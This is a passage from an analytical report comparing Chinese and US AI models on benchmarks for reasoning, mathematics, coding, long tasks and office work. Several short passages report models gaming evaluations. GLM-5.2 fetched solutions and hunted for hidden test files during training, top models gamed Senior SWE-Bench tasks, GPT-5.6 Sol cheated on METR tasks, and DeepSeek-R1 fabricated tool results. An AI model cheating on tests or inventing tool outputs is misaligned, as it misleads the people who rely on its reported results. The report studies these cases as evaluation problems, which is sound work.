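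In both months, tools narrowed the gap or reversed it. If Chinese models were good at answering questions but bad at using tools, tools should have widened it. Tools probably narrowed the gap because a model with a search engine can look up what it never learned. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, it acknowledged that the model lagged in breadth of knowledge, The Decoder reported. Searching can also raise scores because many of the exam's questions are public and a model may come across the answers.

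Kimi K3 improved on these scores in July. Moonshot AI ran the model at maximum reasoning effort and reported 43.5% without tools and 56.0% with them, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. *Kimi K2.6 benchmark results vs GPT-5.4, Claude, Gemini and K2.5* lists scores without tools of 40.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both models came out in February, which puts K3 about five months behind, close to its lag on Epoch's general index.

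On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, K3 was 7.8 points behind Fable 5 but only 1.2 points behind GPT-6 Astra, which scored 57.2% in September. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4 two months after K3 solved 39% of it, so Humanity's Last Exam must depend heavily on something other than mathematical ability.

K3's progress on factual recall was mixed. On a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis (2026), K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for K2.6. But of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 51% instead of declining, up from 39%. As a result, the share of all questions that it got wrong rose slightly, from about 26% to 28%.

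### ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no specialist knowledge, and ordinary people can solve many of them.

In March 2026, Chinese models scored 12% or less. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and Gemini's from AI Stats' *ARC AGI 2*.

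| Date | Chinese model | US model | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | All tested, 12% or less | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 77.1% | At least 65 | At least 24 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3, 60.4% | GPT-5.6, 92.5% | 32 | 8 |
| October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017, 78.1% | GPT-6, 95.0% | 17 | 5 |

The gap shrank a great deal in both points and odds. But the lag is still long. DeepSeek's October score was about a point above Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from February, almost eight months earlier. DeepSeek's score may understate what Chinese developers can do, because V4.1 Flash is one of its smaller models and ARC Prize's list had no scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen4-Max by 20 November.

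Part of the improvement could come from training on this type of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a contest in which the winning team scored 24.03% on a private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, twice the best Chinese score of March 2026. The team built its system for the contest, made heavy use of synthetic puzzles and continued to train its model during the test. Scores may therefore partly reflect whether a developer has worked on such puzzles.

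Scores also depend heavily on a model's reasoning setting. ARC Prize measured Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 12.4% on its low setting and 60.4% on its maximum, which cost $1.59 per puzzle. Two weeks later, ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026) reported that the DeepSeek model scored 61.4% at $0.04 per puzzle, so K3 had cost about 40 times as much for a slightly lower score. Scores also vary between testers. AI Stats lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 69%, but the model scored 63% in CAISI's run.

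The newer ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar interactive environments that the model must learn to navigate. V4.1 Flash scored 5.81% in October, while GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November. However, the top US scores depend on the scaffold. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and achieved a near-perfect score with a custom adapter (Buntz, 2026).

Even a score of 62.7% would leave DeepSeek far behind in points, but perhaps by only a few months. GPT-5.6 scored just 7.78% on ARC Prize's list in July, less than two months before Astra came out. US models improved so abruptly on this test that a single release can open a large gap in points.

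### Olympiad proofs and new mathematics

A correct proof is stronger evidence of mathematical ability than a correct final answer, which a model can reach by guessing or by a flawed argument. Chinese models have some good results on proofs. OpenAI and Google announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Decoder reported that DeepSeek matched them less than five months later and made its model available before either company did.

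Despite this, DeepSeek judged in its V3.2 paper, quoted in Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us*, that closed models were increasing their lead over open ones, particularly on complex tasks.

On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, GPT-5.4 scored 95% and the best open model, Step-3.5-Flash from the Shanghai company StepFun, scored 44.6%, according to Intelligibberish's *GPT-5.4 Scores 95% on USAMO 2026*. But on IMOAnswerBench, which uses short-answer olympiad questions, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 beat Opus 4.8 by 91.0% to 83.5% in AlphaNeural's table. Chinese models may have been weaker at proofs than at short answers, but the two tests involved different models, and DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 came out only after the USA olympiad.

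US models have gone beyond competition problems to research, and OpenAI has published two new results on prime numbers obtained with GPT-6 Astra. Mathematicians had known for more than a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently lowered that figure to 240. Astra helped lower it to 186. The other result improves a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in the known bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

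The evidence on Chinese models comes mainly from competitions and benchmarks, so it can't show whether any of them could do similar work. This is doubtful for the models of mid-2026, because K3 failed 25 of 41 FrontierMath problems, even though these have known answers and a specialist can solve them in hours or days.

### Difficulty and novelty

The best way to check whether "static" is a useful category is to compare one Chinese model with one US model on several tests of this kind. Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5 both have scores on four such tests.

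| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | Fable 5's lead in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | 92.6% | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 56.0% | 63.8% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60.4% | 89.2% | 28.8 | 5.4 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 39% | 87.8% | About 49 | About 11 |

All four tests have fixed answers, but the gap between US and Chinese models ranges from zero to 49 points. Whether a test is static is therefore a poor guide to how far a Chinese model will trail. FrontierMath and the version of Humanity's Last Exam with tools also don't fit the static category neatly, because the model can take many steps before it answers.

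A test's difficulty is a better guide to the size of the gap, but harder tests don't always show larger gaps. Fable 5 scored much lower on Humanity's Last Exam than on ARC-AGI-2, yet its lead over K3 was smaller on Humanity's Last Exam. CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, is harder than either. In AlphaNeural's table, GPT-5.5 led on CritPt with 27.1%, while the Chinese model GLM-5.2 tied with Opus 4.8 at 20.9%.

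Novelty is the explanation that best fits K3's results on these four tests. K3 did well on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions are mostly public, and badly on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private and designed to be unlike anything in a textbook. K3's scores on the first two come from Moonshot, while outside testers produced the others. That difference probably isn't the main reason for the pattern, since GLM-5.2 also scored close to US models on GPQA in CAISI's own tests.

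Chinese models may be worse at reasoning about unfamiliar problems, or they may reason about equally well but have had more practice on public tests. Four tests can't show which explanation is right. The rise on ARC-AGI-2 from 12% to 78% in seven months does show that a weakness on novel puzzles need not last long.

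## Software engineering

In mid-2026, the best Chinese models were close to the best widely available US models on some coding tests and far behind on others that involve similar work. Nearly all of these tests are agentic.

### What the tests involve

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) sorts most tests of coding agents into four groups: fixing an issue in existing code, working in a terminal, very long projects of mixed types, and writing a whole program from scratch.

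SWE-bench Verified belongs to the first group. Its 500 tasks come from real issues on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model receives a bug report and the project's code and has to write a fix. Automated tests then check whether the fix works. SWE-bench Pro has the same format but more complex tasks. DeepSWE has 113 tasks from 91 projects, according to *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (2026). *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explains that software engineers wrote DeepSWE's tasks and checks from scratch to avoid contamination.

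FrontierSWE and SWE-Marathon consist of projects that take hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives examples such as training a weather-forecasting model and rewriting git, a tool for tracking changes to code, in another programming language. SWE-Marathon includes building a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run.

CAISI's unpublished PortBench, in which the model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, is closest to the fourth group. The original code defines what the new program should do, so the difficult part is reproducing all of the original's behaviour.

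For Code Arena's front-end ranking, people compare web pages built by different models and vote for the one they prefer. These votes determine each model's Elo-style rating.

### Bug fixing

Chinese models have caught up on SWE-bench Verified. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists results for 88 model-scaffold combinations, almost all using the same minimal scaffold. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, an August version of DeepSeek V4 Pro 96.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 96.2%, GLM-5.3 95.4%, Claude Fable 5 95.0% and Kimi K3 93.4%. DeepSeek's model solved three fewer tasks than Opus 5 but cost $0.10 per task instead of $1.29. It also solved all 42 tasks in the one-to-four-hour band, while Opus 5 solved 90% of them. Vals AI stopped running the test on new models in September 2026 because it was saturated.

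On SWE-bench Pro, a Chinese model briefly and narrowly led the publicly available models. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 on 7 April 2026 and reported a score of 58.4%. A chart that Quesma (2026) compiled the day before from developers' own figures lists GPT-5.4 at 57.7% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.4%. But Anthropic also released Claude Mythos Preview to selected users in early April, and LLM Stats' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists it at 77.8%, 19 points above GLM-5.1.

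The gap has not closed since then. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a score of 67.7% that Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-Max, released in August. Claude Opus 4.8, released before mid-June, scored 69.2%, and Fable 5 scored 80.0%.

DeepSWE gave very different results from SWE-bench Pro. The percentage scores below come from the GLM-5.2 results table reposted in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2*.

| Model | Country | SWE-bench Pro | DeepSWE |
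|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 69.2 | 58 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 62.1 | 46.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | 60.6 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | 58.6 | 70 |
| GLM-5.1 | China | 58.4 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 55.4 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | US | 54.2 | 10 |

GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 nearly tied on SWE-bench Pro, but GPT-5.5 scored almost four times as high on the newly written tasks. One would expect this if GLM-5.1 had learned a lot from public bug reports and their fixes. But the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a US model, dropped just as much as those of the Chinese models, so if contamination of the training data explains the drop, it isn't limited to Chinese models.

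Chinese developers then improved very quickly. *Beyond Passing Tests* lists developer-reported scores of 67.5% for Kimi K3 and 66.9% for GLM-5.3, under an abbreviation that appears to mean DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Fable 5 scored 70% on the official June leaderboard, as copied in *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models* (theanonymousone, 2026). K3 came out 12 weeks after GPT-5.5, which suggests a lag of about three months. The true lag may be longer, because Moonshot ran K3 in its own scaffold.

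### Web pages

Chinese models get their best results in front-end work, building the part of a website or app that users see. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 ranked second on Code Arena with a rating of 1,595, behind Fable 5 (1,654) and ahead of Opus 4.8 (1,561), according to Digital Applied (2026). Code Arena wasn't collecting new votes on Fable 5 at the time. In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to lead the ranking. Its rating was 1,679, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Decoder reported.

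On the usual Elo scale, K3's 48-point lead means voters would prefer its page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. The advantage is modest, and voters may reward attractive design over sound code.

Two Chinese models also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on *JoyFrontBench* (2026), which tests whether front-end applications work. Across 70 problems, Qwen3.8-Max produced a fully acceptable application in 57.6% of attempts, Kimi K3 in 56.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 55.7%. K3 was less consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding on every attempt for 20% of the problems, compared with 40%. The comparison covers five models and no Claude model, so it can't show whether Chinese models have caught up with the whole US frontier.

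### Projects that take hours

The best-known evidence of parity on long projects is GLM-5.2's FrontierSWE score of 74.4%, against 75.1% for Opus 4.8 and 72.6% for GPT-5.5. Z.ai published these figures, and The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reported them in June 2026.

GLM-5.2's 74.4% is a "dominance" score, which depends on which other models are in the comparison, not the share of projects it completed. The 11 scores in CodeSOTA's *FrontierSWE*, an earlier table without GLM-5.2, average 50%, as expected if dominance is the share of head-to-head comparisons that a model wins. Opus 4.8 scored 83% in that table and 75.1% in Z.ai's, probably because Z.ai's included a stronger rival. GLM-5.2 therefore did about as well against the other models as Opus 4.8 did, but the scores don't show how much of the work either model finished.

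FrontierSWE changed its scoring in September 2026. The new version has 34 projects and scores each attempt from 0 to 100%. Every model gets up to 20 hours per project and makes five attempts in the same scaffold. This should make scores easier to interpret.

The gap between GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 is larger on SWE-Marathon, which has some of the longest coding tasks available. GLM-5.2 scored 13% and Opus 4.8 scored 26%. But GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best public model at the time, which scored 12%. GLM-5.2's predecessor had scored 1% two months earlier.

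The order was similar on two tests of writing whole programs. On NL2Repo, where the model works from a written specification, Opus 4.8 scored 69.7%, GPT-5.5 50.7% and GLM-5.2 48.9%. On ProgramBench, where the model can run the original program but not read its code, the three models scored 71.9%, 70.8% and 63.7%, respectively. These scores include credit for partly working programs. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that when a program had to pass at least 95% of its tests to count, Claude Opus 4.7 reproduced 3% of the programs. The only other models to reproduce any were two older Claude models.

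### PortBench

CAISI published these results in July 2026. Scores are percentages with standard errors. The last two rows show the scores converted to odds and divided by GLM-5.2's odds.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 87.1 ± 1.5 | 89.6 ± 1.4 |
| PortBench | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 | 60.7 ± 4.0 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
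| Odds relative to GLM-5.2, SWE-bench Verified | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Odds relative to GLM-5.2, PortBench | 1.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 5.6 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. CAISI disagreed, because on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%.

These results could reflect contamination, CAISI's limit on how much text a model could use, a poor fit between GLM-5.2 and CAISI's scaffold, or a real difference in skill.

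If contamination from SWE-bench Verified's public bug-fixing tasks had helped only GLM-5.2, every US model should have a larger lead over it on PortBench. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview do, but Opus 4.8's odds of success are 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests. Opus 4.8 also scored eight points higher than Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified but less than one point higher on PortBench. Contamination may have raised scores in both countries, or bug fixing and porting may be different skills.

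Cheating learned in training could also inflate a model's score on a public test whose answers are online. During training, GLM-5.2 downloaded solutions from GitHub and searched for hidden test files more often than its predecessor did. Z.ai disclosed this and built a filter that blocks such actions. US models cheat too. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes removing five of 100 coding tasks because top models had gamed them.

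**Text limits.** CAISI allowed each model 500,000 "weighted" tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and a million on PortBench, using this formula:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Output counts most toward the limit, so a wordier model reaches it sooner. GLM-5.2 is one of the least token-efficient models in its class, according to The Decoder.

When Vals AI set the token limit to each model's maximum, GLM-5.2 scored 82.8% on SWE-bench Verified, 7.5 points higher than in CAISI's run. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained only about 1.5 points each. As a result, GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by six points instead of 12 and no longer trailed GPT-5.5. Vals AI and CAISI also used different scaffolds and prompts, so the token limit may not be the only cause.

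Differences like these probably don't explain the whole PortBench gap. If they changed the odds of success on PortBench as much as on SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.5's odds would still be about 3.5 times GLM-5.2's. The effect could be larger on PortBench, where the model has to write a whole program, but only CAISI can raise the limit to check this.

Changing the scaffold can shift a model's score by more than many of the gaps between US and Chinese models, but these shifts don't consistently favour either country. AkitaOnRails' *LLM Coding Benchmark (May 2026)* (2026) couldn't measure DeepSeek V4 Pro at all in one scaffold, but the model scored 89 out of 100 after a switch to Anthropic's Claude Code. On *JoyFrontBench*, GLM-5.3 gained nine points and rose from last of five to second when the scaffold changed, while Kimi K3 lost 11 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nine.

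GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released within a week of each other in February 2026, were close at fixing bugs. On SWE-rebench, GLM-5 solved 30 tasks on all five attempts and Opus 4.6 solved 34, and each solved 40 at least once. But on Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, where models answer questions about how a codebase works, GLM-5 scored 20.5% and Opus 4.6 scored 30% in the same scaffold. This suggests GLM-5 was worse at understanding unfamiliar code. SWE-bench Verified would partly hide such a weakness, because its tasks come from 12 popular projects, and models have probably seen that code many times in training.

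### Newer independent tests

If the PortBench gap were only an artefact of CAISI's methods, other testers shouldn't find similar gaps. Several have.

In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tested Kimi K2.6 on tasks written by the maintainers of open-source projects. Opus 4.8 led it by 51.8% to 37% on the broadest set, 34.3% to 16% on the main set and 13.4% to 3.8% on the hardest. Measured as a ratio of odds, the gap widens as the tasks get harder, from 1.8 to 2.7 and then 3.9. Opus 4.8 was also far ahead of other US models on the hardest set, where GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%.

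Senior SWE-Bench counts a task as solved "tastefully" only if the code works and meets quality standards, such as following the project's existing practices. In July 2026 Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7%. The best Chinese models were MiniMax M3 at 21.1% and Kimi K3 at 20.2%, both ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 18.1% but well behind GPT-5.5 at 29.5%. Two US models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged the code's quality and might favour code written in the style of their own makers' models. Ehrenberg argues that a panel of judges reduces this risk. M3's text output cost $0.09 per task on average, compared with $2.98 for Fable 5.

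The freelancing company Toptal found an even larger gap in November. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) describes 100 tasks from 87 open-source projects, 76 of them unpublished. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, while Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored between 32% and 34%. Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored about the same as the Chinese models, so the differences among US models were as large as the gap between the two countries' best. The result may understate what the best Chinese models can do, because V4.1 Flash isn't DeepSeek's largest model and Qwen3.8-Max was three months old.

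*Multi-step SWE* (2026) tests models on tasks with five to 15 dependent steps, in which they build on their own earlier code. Fable 5.1 solved 17.8% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 6.9% and Qwen3.8-Max 4.0%. Qwen was clearly behind Fable 5.1, but the margins of error are too wide to tell whether it was also behind Astra.

Kimi K3 came closer to OpenAI's models at making existing programs run faster. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 49.2%, Astra 47.2% and K3 42.5%. Each model attempted the 32 tasks only once, so these differences may be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was clearly ahead of all three.

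K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, may have narrowed some of these gaps. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and scored less than a point below Claude Opus 5.5, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. On Moonshot's own test of long programming tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2%, up from 56.0% for K3. Neither these figures nor Alibaba's claims for Qwen4-Max show how the models would do on unpublished tasks such as those in PortBench or ExpertCrowd-SWE.

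### Evidence from working developers

The team behind Ruby on Rails, a popular framework for building websites, tests models on the kind of work its users do. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%), and the Chinese model Kimi K3 and Fable 5 in 57 each (90%) (Ruby on Rails, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 84%, and Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in 79% each. For this kind of work, a developer would have had little reason to prefer the best US model to K3 on ability alone. But Rails has been public for many years, so models have had plenty of its code to learn from.

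Most tests also leave out much of what developers do with these models. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions from software made by JetBrains, a programming tools company. In longer sessions, developers planned, asked questions about the code, and reviewed and reorganised it, often switching between these activities. A model that matches its rivals at fixing bugs could still be worse at these other tasks.

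Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, built a test of 242 tasks from records of real coding sessions. In 87.6% of the tasks across their two benchmarks, the developer had added or changed requirements after the first message. The test gives the model all the requirements at once, so it doesn't measure how well the model handles changes partway through. Even so, the best combination of model and scaffold solved only 39.3% of the tasks. Switching only the scaffold changed a model's score by up to 8.4 points. Across three runs of the same task with the same model and scaffold, the outcome varied in 22.8% of cases. A developer who tries two models once each on a real job could therefore easily pick the weaker one.

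## Long tasks, tool use and office work

In 2026, Chinese models were furthest behind US models on some tests of office work. This fits the usual view that they trail most on long tasks, where a model has more chances to make a mistake. But on another test of office work, a Chinese model beat a US flagship released less than two months earlier, and a Chinese model also led a well-known test of web search.

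### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how models handle long tasks is the *time horizon*, introduced in March 2025 by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it should complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The model itself usually takes several times less.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then attempts each task six times with access to tools, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve for the model's probability of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t. In symbols:

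p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in CAISI's formula, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. The method is close to item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the measure of a task's difficulty.

The time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how hard it is for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks get hardly any harder for models as the time humans need rises from about two minutes to 30. Raising a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

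METR's estimates of time horizons are least certain for the strongest models, because it has few very long tasks. Its enlarged set of 228 tasks included 31 that take humans eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of those and estimated the rest. It put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729. By May 2026 it was warning that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable.

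A small set of tasks is also easy to train for. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most at the time, mainly hacking puzzles and machine-learning jobs. It argued that the makers of Kimi or DeepSeek could raise their models' time horizons by training on similar material.

### How errors add up

If a model gets each step of a job right with probability r, and a single wrong step ruins the job, its chance of completing n steps is rⁿ. The table shows this chance for a model that gets 99% of steps right and one that gets 97% right.

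| Steps | 99% per step | 97% per step | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
| 50 | 60.5% | 21.8% | 38.7 |
| 100 | 36.6% | 4.8% | 31.8 |

A two-point gap in success rate per step becomes a 39-point gap over 50 steps. This is a common explanation for why a model that seems almost as good in short exchanges does much worse on long tasks.

However, it explains a larger score gap, not a longer lag. Suppose the leader's reliability was 97% per step eight months ago. The leader would then have completed 74% of ten-step jobs and 22% of 50-step jobs, the same as the follower does now, so the follower is eight months behind on both. The lag would be longer on long jobs only if the follower were worse at something that short jobs don't require, such as keeping to a plan or noticing its own mistakes.

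The calculation unrealistically assumes that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others and that the model never recovers from an error. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes the model's horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random slips were the main cause of failure, it should have had mixed results on most of the tasks.

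The success rate of OpenAI's own research agents also seems to fall more slowly than the formula implies. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that they completed 46% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. If doubling a task's length doubled its number of independent steps, the rate would have fallen from 46% to about 21%.

A model's ability to fix its mistakes can matter as much as its accuracy. A model that gets 97% of steps right and fixes two-thirds of its mistakes will do as well as one that gets 99% right and fixes none.

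### METR's results for Chinese models

In early 2025, METR tested DeepSeek-R1 on 76 tasks and estimated a horizon of 35 minutes (*DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results*). This was slightly better than OpenAI's o1-preview and much worse than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after R1, had a horizon of 56 minutes on a somewhat different set of tasks.

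R1 did worse on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, than on the general tasks. Its RE-Bench results were comparable to GPT-4o's, and it needed 16 hours per problem to do about as well as o1 did in one hour. METR summarised its findings as a seven-month lag. Measured by release dates, R1 was about four months behind on the general tasks, where its results resembled o1-preview's, and about eight months behind on RE-Bench.

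The best early evidence for the common belief comes from comparing R1 with DeepSeek's previous model, V3. R1 scored 30 and 38 percentage points higher than V3 on two tests of competitive programming, but its time horizon was 35 minutes, only two minutes longer than V3's. METR's staff saw R1 make up the results of tools it had not used and fail to debug its own code over several attempts. They suspected that basic training for agentic work could improve it a lot.

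In June 2025 METR reported on newer DeepSeek and Qwen models and found that the best Chinese models were about level with the best US models of late 2024. US models had improved since then, and OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes.

These results may slightly understate the Chinese models' abilities. METR's *Evaluation reports* show that it tested DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models without the companies' involvement, but tested all the listed US models in partnership with their developers. METR ran R1 on another company's servers and made only a moderate effort to find the best setup for it.

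METR also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, according to its *Progress Report* (2025), and added the model to its published horizons in November 2025. Over the next six months it added eight US models and no Chinese ones. METR prioritizes models that matter for assessing the risks of autonomous AI. To evaluate an open-weight model, it must also find a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of METR's private tasks.

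By the time Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, a comparison would have been difficult anyway. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but the model cheated on some tasks. The model's time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it left out those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

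*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with new tasks, some of which take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a time horizon of about a working week for models such as GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

Such rapid growth turns a modest lag into a large difference in horizon. Chinese models trail by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to early 2025, a model that far behind has half the leader's horizon. If they double every 3.6 months, it has about a quarter. Comparing only the horizons would therefore suggest that Chinese developers were falling further behind, even if the lag in months had stayed the same.

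### Tool use and web search

In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on one test of tool use, MCP-Atlas, but was well behind it on another, Tool-Decathlon. Both tests connect the model to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of giving models access to tools. MCP-Atlas mostly requires the model to gather information and give an answer, which is then marked. Tool-Decathlon requires the model to make changes across several applications, and a program checks whether the applications end up in the right state. GLM-5.2 may have been better at finding information than at acting on it, but one pair of models is not much evidence.

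Web search is a strength for Chinese models. When Kimi K3 was released, it led BrowseComp, an OpenAI test made up of questions whose answers are hard to find online but short and easy to check. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* describes K3 as designed partly for web research that runs to hundreds of queries.

A task that takes hundreds of search queries isn't necessarily long in METR's sense. METR excludes work that many people could easily divide among themselves, and gives searching a 10-million-word text as an example. Most mistakes in a search also do little harm, because the model can try another query, whereas a wrong entry in a company's accounts can cause errors in everything that depends on it.

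K3 was at or near the top of eight agentic tests at its release, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi cautioned that all of K3's benchmark scores came from its maximum effort setting, which typically used many more tokens than Fable or Sol in similar tests. He thought K3 was probably weaker in practice than on benchmarks, and guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four months.

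### Office work

On 19 June 2026 Artificial Analysis released a new test of office work, apparently the one it calls AA-Briefcase, in which models must sift through messy files and weigh conflicting information. Hindustan Times reported that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 beat GPT-5.5, which was less than two months older, on this test. GLM-5.2 had come out six days before the test, so Z.ai could not have trained it on the test. Artificial Analysis also runs the test itself, which makes the result more credible than a developer's own score.

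In July Artificial Analysis (2026) found that K3 took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 on the same test. Some of the delay customers would see came from Moonshot's servers rather than the model. K3 also used 83 turns and 120,000 output tokens per task, up from 54 turns and 42,000 tokens for K2.6.

Chinese models do much worse on tests by Surge AI, a company that sells training and evaluation data to AI developers. In Surge's DAYJOB tests, models work on long professional assignments in finance, healthcare and tax. The tax test has 50 assignments and 1,789 files, and the model has to spot issues that the client may have missed. In another Surge test, GDP.xlsx, models answer questions about professional spreadsheets. The table shows scores in percent from Surge AI's *Benchmarks* as of November 2026.

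| Model | Country | Finance | Healthcare | Tax | Spreadsheets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | US | 42.5 | 48.3 | 9.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | US | 37.3 | 28.4 | 4.8 | 22.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | US | 18.3 | 11.2 | not listed | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US | 11.8 | 4.4 | not listed | not listed |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 17.0 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | 12.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 | not listed |
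| GLM-5.3 | China | 11.0 | 4.4 | 0.4 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | China | 8.8 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 20.3 |
| Kimi K3 | China | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 13.4 |

Opus 5.5 scored two and a half times as high as K3.1 Pro in finance. In healthcare, Opus 5.5 scored 48.3%, while no Chinese model reached 7%.

The lag in finance is short, at a little over four months, despite the large score gap. K3.1 Pro, released in late October, came within 1.3 points of Fable 5, which was out by 12 June. The score gap is large because US scores rose very fast. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February, scored 0.3% on the same test.

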